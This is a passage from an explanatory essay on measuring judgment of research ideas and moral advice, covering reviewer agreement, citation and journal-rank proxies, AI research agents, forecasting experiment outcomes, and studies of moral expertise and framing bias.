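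Low agreement can also make two groups of proposals look equally good when they aren't. In a separate comparison, without a discussion stage, researchers preferred proposals by Opus 4.6 to human-written ones about half the time. The model may write proposals as well as people do, but the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time. If their choices were mostly noise, even a large difference in quality could have produced a tie. Baig and colleagues treat the result as mostly noise.

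### What the models got wrong

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs. The other 18 models scored between 41% and 59%. With so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so most of the models' scores were indistinguishable from chance. The comparison with people slightly favours the people, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone.

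Some of the models' errors were plain mistakes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 also apparently focused on how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told judges not to, because all the proposals answered well enough. It matched the researchers on 69% of pairs written for different questions, but only 31% of pairs written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, its agreement on same-question pairs rose to 47%. There were only 18 same-question pairs, but other models mostly showed the same pattern.

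Another difference, over novelty, is harder to call a mistake. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, easier to carry out or more novel. The models' answers about novelty had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences, but almost none with the models' own preferences, which mostly followed importance. So the models could apparently tell which idea was newer, but gave this little weight. Whether they should have given it more depends on how much novelty matters, and the researchers disagreed about that.

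### Error, forecast or value

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why the researchers disagreed. Fable 5 summarised the transcripts, helped list the causes, and assigned a main cause to each of 129 disagreements. The share of disagreements assigned to each cause is therefore rough, but the shares give some idea of how much of the disagreement further work could remove.

| Main cause | Share | Type of disagreement |
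|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Error |
| One researcher didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Error |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Error |
| It was unclear how well the proposal answered the question | 5% | Unclear task |
| They expected different empirical results | 23% | Forecast |
| They weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently | 21% | Value |
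| Other causes | 19% | Unclear |

About a third of the disagreements came from errors of reading or knowledge. These are the easiest to fix, since someone can reread the proposal or look up the earlier paper. If the panel averages the scores instead, part of the error stays in the result.

Almost a quarter of the disagreements were about forecasts, such as whether a technique that works in one setting will work in others. More reading won't settle these. Sometimes a small experiment will, but often the researchers would have to wait for AI systems that don't exist yet.

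About a fifth of the disagreements were about values. In one discussion, a researcher favoured a project to check whether tricks that make a language model break its rules leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons and agreed to disagree. A funder could settle such cases by telling its reviewers how much novelty counts. This would raise agreement, but it wouldn't show that the funder had chosen the right weight.

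In practice, forecasts and values are hard to separate. A safety project's importance depends partly on which dangers future AI systems will pose, so two researchers who seem to value importance differently may instead expect different futures. The 21% may therefore overstate how much they would still disagree if they knew what would happen.

If a third of the disagreements were errors that discussion could correct, overall agreement should have risen, but it didn't. Perhaps the researchers corrected their misreadings but then came to disagree for other reasons, because each pair heard different arguments. There may also be too little data to tell.

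### AI agents on open research questions

Another way to study judgment about research directions is to let someone choose and pursue one, then examine the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did this with AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and use the web on their own. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how models that work with tables can detect when new data differ from earlier data.

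For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and rented computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in more depth than an ordinary reviewer with a few hours.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. Their criticisms included poorly motivated experiments and conclusions that didn't follow from the evidence.

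The authors noted that their own early approaches resembled the agents' first hypotheses. But both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, after testing them on datasets too small to settle much. They never fundamentally changed course after that, though both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. At least in these two cases, coming up with a promising direction seems to have been easier than judging whether to keep it.

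There are reasons to be cautious. There were only two papers, and the authors knew that an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. But both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which can be checked without any taste, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for it without review. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways.

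The agents also had AI reviewers, and their results seem to support the claim that judging is easier. One reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the objections that the authors later made. But it listed the most serious ones alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The agents also gave too much weight to an outside reviewing tool that had recommended accepting their early drafts.

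Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be better at judging research than at doing it, but they acknowledge that a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good, because both papers were bad. To test whether the AI reviewer can recognise good research, someone would also have to show it the original authors' papers, without saying which were which.

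## Research directions: later results as a late answer key

It usually takes a long time to learn whether a research direction was worth choosing. But for decisions made years ago, researchers can compare the verdicts with what happened next. They need a proxy for success, and have mostly used citations, the rank of the journal that published the work, or the results of the experiments.

### Did reviewers foresee the citations?

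Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often the submitted papers had been cited. They used the logarithm of each citation count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the result. Among the 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' average quality score had a correlation of 0.05 with later citations, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The reviewers had also answered yes or no to whether each paper might have a major impact. Those answers predicted citations a little better, with a correlation of 0.16. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews (0.25), although nobody had meant that score as a forecast. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also makes a paper more likely to be cited.

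Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared at other conferences or in journals. Among these, quality scores correlated with citations at 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Part of that contrast may be a statistical effect. The conference accepted papers mainly for their high scores, so the accepted papers' scores lie close together, which weakens the correlation, just as removing essay 10 did for Anna and Ben. If scores followed a bell curve and predicted citations equally well for all submissions, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply one of about 0.15 among the accepted papers. The measured correlation was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. That is lower than expected, but not by enough to show that reviewers are worse at judging good papers.

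The scores predicted citations poorly. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. The reviewers may not have made a mistake, though, because their instructions treated quality and impact as separate. A rigorous paper on a question that few people study can deserve a high score and still collect few citations. So the low correlation could mean that reviewers judge quality badly or that citations measure something other than quality, and we can't tell which from more citation data.

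### A judge trained on citations

Citations are more predictable than the reviewers' scores suggest. Tong and colleagues trained their paper-judging language model on 720,341 matched pairs of papers, where one paper in each pair had clearly more citations. For each pair, the model read both titles and abstracts, then wrote several answers, each with its reasoning and a choice. An answer received a reward of 1 if it chose the more-cited paper and 0 if it didn't. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the average for that pair.

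Tong and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 new pairs, showing it each pair in both orders and marking the pair correct only if the model chose correctly both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The model scored 69.7% before training and 82.7% afterwards. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6%. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 is 11 pairs in 1,000, which could easily be luck.

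The trained judge did just as well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. Its training also helped when both papers were linked to the same academic, so it hasn't merely learned which authors are famous. But all the training pairs had a clear winner, and a funder often has to choose between proposals with similar prospects.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a generator, a second model that reads a recent paper and suggests several follow-up projects. The judge compares every suggestion with every other, and each suggestion's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. After training, the larger of two generators produced ideas that beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time.

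Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided these contests by majority vote. Nobody carried out the ideas, so there were no results to cite. One model judge had rewarded the generator's ideas during training, and other model judges then found them better. In a further test, the generator's ideas competed against ideas from the three models that voted.

This isn't completely circular, because the voters were different models from the one that gave the rewards. GPT-5.4's score also shows that a general model can forecast the citations of real papers quite well. But different models often make the same mistakes. When Tong and colleagues trained a generator using the judge as it was before it had learned from the citation pairs, that generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. So most of the improvement over an even split didn't need citation data, and the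 generator may largely have learned what language models find impressive. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that untested ideas may not have the impact their scores predict, and propose carrying some of them out.

### Journal rank as the answer key

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to using citations as a training signal because they accumulate over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks, and aren't available to reviewers when they decide. Gong and colleagues used journal rank instead, because it records the decision to publish.

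Gong and colleagues' most detailed test is in management research. The management specialists among them sorted 19 journals into four tiers and picked 30 recent articles from each. They reduced every article to a short pitch that gave its research question and theory but no methods, results, authors or journal name. Human experts and models then judged which tier each pitch came from. The experts were 48 journal editors and editorial board members, who rated eight pitches each. The best model was a small one that the team had fine-tuned (trained further) on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers.

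| Judge | Pitches placed in the right tier |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% |
| Average individual expert | 36.2% |
| Majority of junior researchers | 40.8% |
| Majority of experts | 41.6% |
| Best fine-tuned model | 59.2% |

The majority figures leave out pitches on which the vote was tied, which for the experts was about a quarter of them.

Gong and colleagues take the result as evidence that a model can learn a field's taste better than the field's experts can apply it. The fine-tuned models were more confident when they were right. Across eight social sciences, the most confident tenth of their predictions were 94.6% correct on average. One larger model also kept most of its accuracy when given only a brief statement of each idea.

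But the tier describes the journal rather than the idea, so the model may have learned only what these journals publish. If a leading journal favours certain theories, a model can place a pitch correctly by recognising them, even if the idea is poor. The model had seen thousands of labelled examples, while the experts had to rely on their experience. The experts also judged pitches without the methods and results that the journals had seen. An expert can be right that an idea is weak and still be marked wrong if excellent data got the article into a top journal.

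A second test suggests that much of the fine-tuned models' advantage came from placing the boundaries between tiers more accurately. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the frontier models, named the right tier for only 38.8% of pitches. But given two pitches from different tiers, it picked the higher-tier one 77.3% of the time. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% on the first task and 84.3% on the second. So Gemini compared pitches fairly well but misjudged how good one had to be to count as "exceptional". Six of the eleven frontier models never put a pitch in the lowest tier.

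The experts may have had the same problem. Their exact verdicts agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.05), but their agreement rose to 0.31 on a measure that counts near misses as partial agreement. They apparently shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but used different cutoffs for their verdicts.

The boundaries between categories also change over time. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 placed 46.7% of the recent pitches correctly, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on newer articles. It called too many pitches "exceptional", which Gong and colleagues attribute to increased competition for space in the top journals. More competition doesn't make an idea worse, so at least this part of what the models learned is about journals rather than the quality of ideas.

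Journal rank is open to much the same objection as citations, because it uses a journal's prestige, which already influences citations, as the answer key. Where an article appears also depends on how ambitious its authors were in choosing where to submit it and which reviewers they happened to get. Outside management, Gong and colleagues checked their tiers against citation statistics and established journal lists, so citations partly determined the rankings that were meant to replace citations.

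The result shows that the model predicts journal tiers better than experts do, which would help an author decide where to submit. It shows better judgment of ideas only to the extent that journals choose good ideas, which the study doesn't independently measure. Gong and colleagues call journal rank a proxy and warn that their models may have learned the journals' preference for incremental work. To test whether the model judges ideas or only predicts journal tiers, someone could try it on articles whose later history contradicts their rank, such as a celebrated finding that failed to replicate.

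### Ideas before and after the experiments

Trying an idea is a more direct way to find out whether it is good. One research group did this in two stages, using research ideas about language models. In the first stage, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), over 100 researchers wrote or reviewed ideas. The reviewers, who didn't know whether a person or a language model had written each idea, rated the model's ideas as more novel than the human ones but slightly less feasible.

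Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers each carry out one of these ideas. The researchers chose a topic but got a random idea within it, 19 from people and 24 from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. On average they spent 103 hours on the experiments and a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. All scores are out of 10:

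| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell by one to two points on every measure, while scores for the human ideas fell only on the overall measure. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four measures. The human ideas ended with higher scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The difference looks significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

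For a funder, the most important result is that reviewers' scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases. Among the AI ideas, those that had excited reviewers most on paper even tended to excite them less afterwards.

The reviewers' comments help explain why. Before the experiments, many reviewers judged an idea on the assumption that it would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the proposed method might be ineffective. After the experiments, reviewers asked whether the method beat simple alternatives, whether the measurements were sound and how much computing it needed. They had hardly mentioned some of these issues before.

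Some AI proposals also included more work than could be done in a three-month project. One included a plan to recruit native speakers of several languages to rate a model's answers, and a reviewer had praised that part. The researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI ideas lost a planned human study in this way. Leaving those six ideas out didn't change the main result.

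The study has a few limitations. The people who carried out the human ideas worked about 19 hours longer on average than those who carried out the AI ideas, though reviewers rated both groups' code equally good. All the ideas were about prompting language models. Because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, the study is better evidence about how experts judge ideas than about how good current models' ideas are.

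The scores given after the experiments are also reviewers' opinions. They are better informed, because the reviewers could see what had happened, but no independent fact settles whether a project deserves a 4 or a 6 for excitement. Si and colleagues compared judgments of plans with judgments of results, and a funder has to decide with only a judgment of the plan.

### Predicting which method will win

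Some experimental results can be scored without reviewers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published AI papers and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it consult earlier papers, and tested it on 1,585 later pairs. It was right on 77.0% of them. Without fine-tuning, general models did no better than guessing.

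Wen and colleagues then gave 45 pairs to specialists in language processing, with five specialists judging each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the fine-tuned system was right on 29 (64.4%). With so few pairs, this gap is only moderate evidence that the system is better. Still, even picking the best expert for each topic after seeing the results raised the experts' accuracy to only 60.0%.

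Wen and colleagues also report that individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, and compare this with agreement at NeurIPS. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. The experts therefore agreed with each other only a little more than they would have by chance, and their combined verdict was no better than a guess.

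This may be what we should expect from people who get little feedback. A researcher might find out how a few dozen of her own hunches turned out, and each answer takes months. The model was fine-tuned on 6,000 answers. Rapid feedback is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, and fine-tuning provides more of it than a research career does. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each prediction, so they might have done better with more time.

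Neither this system nor Gong and colleagues' best model outputs reasons for its verdicts. When Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason before answering, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to about 48%. Gong and colleagues' reasoning model reached only 40.3%, well below the models that output only a tier. A funder who relied on the more accurate versions would get a forecast without an argument they could challenge.

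Published papers are also an unusual sample of research, because researchers tend to publish a new method when it beats the old ones. A model could therefore score well by picking the newer method. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that their system was about as accurate when the older method had won. They also tested it on unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' study, comparing each new idea with a standard method. It was right on 21 of 33 (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to much smaller models, using pairs from public leaderboards.

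Of all the proxies, benchmark results come closest to a real answer key, because an experiment's result doesn't depend on who likes the idea. But they measure something narrower than the value of a research direction. A system that predicts benchmark results might forecast whether one design of the lie detector for language models will catch more lies than another, but not whether three years spent on lie detectors will prove a good use of the researchers' time, because no benchmark measures that.

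### One researcher's taste

Some recent work gives up on a common answer key and uses each researcher's own preferences instead. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, explicitly reject a single definition of a good idea. They had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 research ideas, then trained a separate model to predict each rater's preferences. They also tested each model on the other raters' preferences:

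| Whose ratings the model learned from | Accuracy for PhD researcher 1 | Accuracy for PhD researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD researcher 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD researcher 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

The two researchers' tastes were less personal than the method assumes. A model trained on one researcher's ratings predicted the other's choices almost as well as a model trained on the other's own ratings. The language models' tastes were much further from both researchers'. Haiku's taste was useless for predicting what the second researcher would like, which is a reason for caution about using language models in place of human judges of research ideas.

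Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried to learn a researcher's taste from only 15 comparisons. Their system first scores each proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality. For a given researcher, it then predicts a preference between two proposals from

U = w₁x₁ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments,

where each *x* is the difference between the proposals on one criterion, and each *w* is the weight that the researcher gives to it. The adjustments cover preferences that depend on context. The system prefers the first proposal if U is positive. It starts with weights meant to represent researchers in general, then adapts them to the individual.

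For seven quantum computing researchers, the general weights and rules scored 0.680 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Adapting them to each researcher raised the score only to 0.693, a difference that means little with ten test comparisons per person. Two of the researchers made opposite choices about the same pairs of proposals, so there were real differences to learn. The general version isn't an independent standard, because it learned from verdicts that language models reached with the help of evidence that emerged after the proposals.

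Personal models make sense for plural questions, where an average may match nobody's opinion. But a personal model counts as accurate when it agrees with its researcher, even if she is wrong. A perfectly accurate model of a physicist in 1870 would have recommended more work on the aether. For late questions, judging models by agreement loses the main benefit of waiting, which is that events can show someone's taste was bad.

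### Projects that nobody carried out

Nearly all of these answer keys cover only work that somebody carried out. Even the lowest of Gong and colleagues' four tiers consists of published articles, and Wen and colleagues took their main test from published experiments. Cortes and Lawrence could trace many rejected papers because researchers can send a finished paper elsewhere after a conference turns it down, whereas a rejected proposal often leads to no research.

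It is hard to tell whether a funding panel has any skill when only the proposals it funds produce results. Suppose a foundation funds 20 of 100 proposals, and 8 of the 20 succeed. If only 5% of the other 80 would have succeeded, the panel chose extremely well. If 40% would have, it did no better than a random draw. The foundation's records would look the same in both cases. A model trained on those records would have the same limitation, since they don't show which rejected proposals would have worked.

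The foundation could find out by funding a few rejected proposals at random and supporting them as it does the others. Si and colleagues' experiment comes close to this, because it assigned ideas to researchers at random, regardless of how reviewers had judged the ideas. But this is expensive. The experiment's 43 projects took about 4,400 hours of work and cost roughly $114,000 in pay, excluding computing costs and reviewers' fees, even though they were small projects meant to take three months. A foundation that funds three-year research agendas could afford to test only a handful of its rejections this way, and it would need many more to detect a modest difference in success rates. It would also have to define success in advance, or the panel could call its own choices successful whatever happened.

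## Moral advice and ethical argument

A foundation that doubts its judgment can fund a few rejected proposals and see what comes of them. An exhausted man who promised his mother never to put her in a care home can't run a similar test, because he can't both keep the promise and break it. Even if he could see how each choice would turn out, he might not know which was right, since she might be safer in the home but feel betrayed there.

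### What there is to check

A friend checking the advice to break the promise could start with the *facts*. If the adviser says the nearest home has a nurse on duty at night, the friend can call the home to check. How fast the dementia will progress is harder to establish, but the mother's doctors can estimate it without a moral theory.

She could also check the *reasoning*. The adviser may have argued that promises don't bind people in circumstances they couldn't have foreseen. The friend can reply that he did foresee this, since he made the promise to reassure his mother about this kind of decline. The argument then fails, even if he would be right to break the promise.

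Or the adviser could ask whether the advice *fits his values*. She may have assumed that he cares more about his health than about keeping his word, and he can correct her if she is wrong. But an exhausted man may describe his values differently after a week of sleep. Advice can also fit someone's values and still be bad. For example, a man who wants to cheat his sister out of an inheritance could get accurate, well-reasoned advice that gives him what he wants.

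The last thing to check is the *conclusion*, that he ought to break the promise. Advice can pass the other checks and still reach the wrong conclusion, and bad reasoning can reach the right one by luck. The friend can check the facts by phone and ask him about his values, but it isn't clear whom she could ask about the conclusion.

### Are there moral experts?

She could ask someone who is better than most people at moral questions, if there are such people. When Peter Singer wrote *Moral Experts* (1972), leading philosophers tended to say there weren't. Gilbert Ryle, for example, had argued that knowing right from wrong is a matter of caring about it, so an honest man isn't an expert at anything. Singer replies that Ryle picked an easy case. Honesty is often simple for people who care about it, but it can conflict with charity. If a wealthy man overpays someone by mistake, should they tell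 him or give the money to famine relief? Caring about doing right doesn't answer that, and many well-meaning people in history have been badly wrong.

Singer's own argument has four premises:

1. No society's moral code is perfect and undisputed, so a good person can't simply follow it and has to think for herself.
2. Thinking a moral question through means gathering facts, deciding which ones are relevant, combining them with a basic moral view, and guarding against bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat has to find out what animals feel, and allow for the fact that she likes steak.
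3. None of this is easy, and people who know moral concepts and arguments and have plenty of time do it better.
4. Such people therefore reach soundly based conclusions more often than others do.

Singer concludes that moral expertise is possible. The first two premises are hard to deny. The third is plausible for facts and arguments but less so for bias, as an experiment described below suggests. The fourth depends on what "soundly based" means. If it means well supported by facts and argument, he has shown that some people are better at the parts of advice that we could already check. If it means *right*, he must also show that people who reason well from their basic moral view end up nearer the truth, and they won't if that view is mistaken. A learned utilitarian and a learned Kantian could both follow all of Singer's steps and give the man opposite advice.

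Lohmar's *Our Epistemic Superiors in Moral Matters* defends moral experts with a different argument. Most of us would trust the answer we'd give after preparing properly more than the one we'd give now. Moral philosophers have prepared even more, so we should regard them as more reliable too. The comparison is appealing but imperfect, because my future self probably shares my basic values and a philosopher may not.

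The philosopher Sarah McGrath agrees that moral experts could exist, but doubts that we can tell who they are. She explained her view in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. A student who accepts a history professor's view about which Nazi was the worst is relying on the professor's knowledge of what the Nazis did. McGrath calls this impure moral deference, and nobody finds it strange. In pure moral deference, the other person has no extra information. Her example is a man who knows the facts about factory farming and thinks eating meat seems fine, but becomes a vegetarian because his wife tells him it's wrong. Nobody would be surprised if he turned left because she has a better sense of direction, but giving up meat for the same kind of reason seems odd.

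Deferring to other people about morality seems odd, and one possible explanation is that there are no moral facts. If there were, some people would be better than others at finding them, and the rest of us could sensibly defer to those people, as we defer to physicists. McGrath, a moral realist, rejects this explanation. Deferring can seem odd even when there are plain facts, as when two people look out of the same window and one asks the other what the weather is like. She thinks people can get moral knowledge by deferring, provided they pick the right person.

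Her case that we can't pick the right person comes from a paper of 2008, which Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, lays out and disputes:

1. To identify moral experts, we would need an independent and uncontroversial check on who gets moral questions right, and we have none.
2. Philosophers have studied these questions at length without converging on answers.
3. So even if there are moral experts, nobody can tell who they are, including the experts.
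4. On a hotly contested question, then, I have as much reason to suspect a mistake in my own view as in my opponent's.

Anyone can test their sense of direction by driving to the stadium, but according to the first premise, ethics has no comparable test. That seems right to me, at least for disputes about basic values. Sherman argues against the fourth step. If everyone's moral judgment is equally credible, large majorities are probably right. Sherman tentatively thinks nothing is inherently wrong with human cloning, but a large majority of Americans in a 2014 poll disagreed, so he would have to become *confident* that it is wrong. Past majorities that accepted slavery would also have to count.

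McGrath later conceded part of this, accepting that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over their opponents', because the money in the slave trade skewed their opponents' judgment. No independent check proves that money distorts moral views, but money certainly distorts views on other subjects. We can therefore sometimes recognise a bad judge even when we can't recognise the best one. If the man's brother will inherit the family house unless it is sold to pay for the care home, the brother's opinion about the promise deserves less weight.

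People have also tried to turn one expert's verdicts into an answer key. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program for medical ethics. For each case, an ethicist judged how strongly four duties, such as respect for the patient's autonomy, applied to each possible response, then said which response was right. The program worked out a rule that reproduced her verdicts. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and at best it could predict what its own trainer would say.

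### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Researchers can test moral experts without an answer key by changing something that shouldn't affect their judgments. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman did this with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

The participants judged versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker with a heavy backpack in front of it. In Drop, someone can pull a lever that drops a person onto the track. Everyone saw Switch and one of the other two, in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

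Switch got an average rating of 3.2 when people saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it second. Since 4 is neutral, the average verdict went from slightly good to slightly bad. The order also affected how many people gave both cases the same rating:

| | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch, all participants | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch, all participants | 46% | 70% |
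| Both pairs, professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| Both pairs, other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

One of the main questions in the literature on these cases is whether pushing someone is morally different from diverting the boxcar. Many participants' answers apparently depended on which case they saw first. The order seems to have affected ethics specialists more than other philosophers, but the comparison included only 99 specialists and the difference could be chance.

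The wording mattered even more. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. One programme saves 200 for certain, and the other has a one in four chance of saving everyone and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Across this and a similar scenario about a nuclear accident, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text gave the number of people saved, and 79% when it gave the number who would die. For the other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

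Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, but the order and wording affected their answers as much as the other participants'. Philosophers who said they were experts on these problems, or had a stable opinion about them, were no less affected.

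Some people may read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to choose differently under the two wordings. Schwitzgebel and Cushman answer that the same wording should have had the same effect in the second scenario people saw, and it didn't. A better objection is that participants reached these verdicts in a minute or two, while a philosopher who writes about the trolley problem has compared the cases many times. The evidence on general principles is also mixed. One such principle is the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the pair's 2012 study, philosophers' support for the doctrine ranged from 46% to 62% depending on the order of the cases. In the newer study, the order made no detectable difference.

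This is a problem for Singer's claim that experts are better at eliminating bias, but not necessarily for his claim that they are better with arguments. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite earlier research in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than the comparison groups, which included schoolteachers.

### Advice that readers prefer

If nobody can identify the experts, a researcher can ask ordinary readers which advice is better. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' moral questions in the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. Ratings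 for nuance did not differ significantly. Scientific American quotes the preprint's claim that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

That claim doesn't follow from the ratings. The raters said which advice *seemed* more morally correct, and nobody had an independent way to tell whether it was. Using 9,000 raters would measure readers' preferences more precisely, but it wouldn't show whether those preferences are right. Condorcet's jury theorem doesn't help either, because it assumes each rater is right more often than not, and that is in doubt.

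Style may explain some of the preference for GPT-4's moral evaluations. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which, and they rated GPT-4's higher. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that undergraduates wrote the human evaluations and attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to its style.

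In another comparison with Appiah, researchers tried to control for style by giving GPT-4 a sample of his writing to imitate. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* concludes that people's trust in such advice depends partly on its quality and partly on whether they know its source. The label didn't change the quality of the advice, so these readers were influenced at least partly by their opinion of the adviser, though a reader may have good reasons to trust a philosopher more than a program.

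Readers who see one answer at a time will also miss some faults. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the researcher Maier warns that advice which people rate highly isn't necessarily sounder. His team found that language models favoured inaction more strongly than people do. The models' advice also depended on whether the wording made an option a "yes" or a "no", a yes–no bias that people don't have. Suppose the man asks whether he should keep his promise, and the model answers no and gives sympathetic reasons. If he had asked whether he should *break* it, the model might have answered no again, with equally sympathetic reasons, and a reader rating only one of the answers couldn't notice the contradiction.

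Readers' ratings are still useful for some purposes, such as judging whether advice is kindly worded. That depends on how suitable readers respond to it, and someone who finds advice insulting probably won't follow it.

### Noticing that there is a moral question

People have to notice an ethical problem before they can judge it. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers, and reviewers could flag a paper for an ethics review by specialists. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that one committee flagged 23 of the shared papers and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both.

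If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected number flagged by both would have been about 0.6 out of 882, so they did a little better than chance. They agreed on 95.6% of the papers because the vast majority were flagged by neither. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.11, compared with about 0.35 for decisions to accept or reject.

This doesn't show that the reviewers had different moral views. A flag is only a request for a second look, and Beygelzimer and colleagues say that reviewers were unsure which papers to flag. One committee may have overlooked a problem that it would have recognised at once if someone had mentioned it. When a flag comes without an argument, we can't tell whether the committees disagreed about ethics or one of them missed something.

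### Judging arguments instead of conclusions

Since conclusions are so hard to check, one proposal is to check the arguments and leave the conclusions open. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) applies this to "conceptual questions". These questions, which include most questions in ethics, have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for resolving them, but people can still make progress on them by debating.

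Their first thesis is that people can evaluate arguments on such questions. They think arguments are less contentious than conclusions, that an argument is easier to judge alongside existing arguments on the topic, and that judging one aspect at a time sometimes helps. Their second thesis is that evaluating arguments helps people reach conclusions.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. Bob objects that it can't handle worlds with infinite amounts of welfare. Without having to decide whether utilitarianism is true, Alice's friends and enemies can agree that this objection is sensible, and that it becomes nearly irrelevant if she said at the start that she was only talking about finite cases.

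The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains short texts that defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. The experts give seven scores between 0 and 1:

- *Centrality*: how much the position depends on the claims that the critique attacks.
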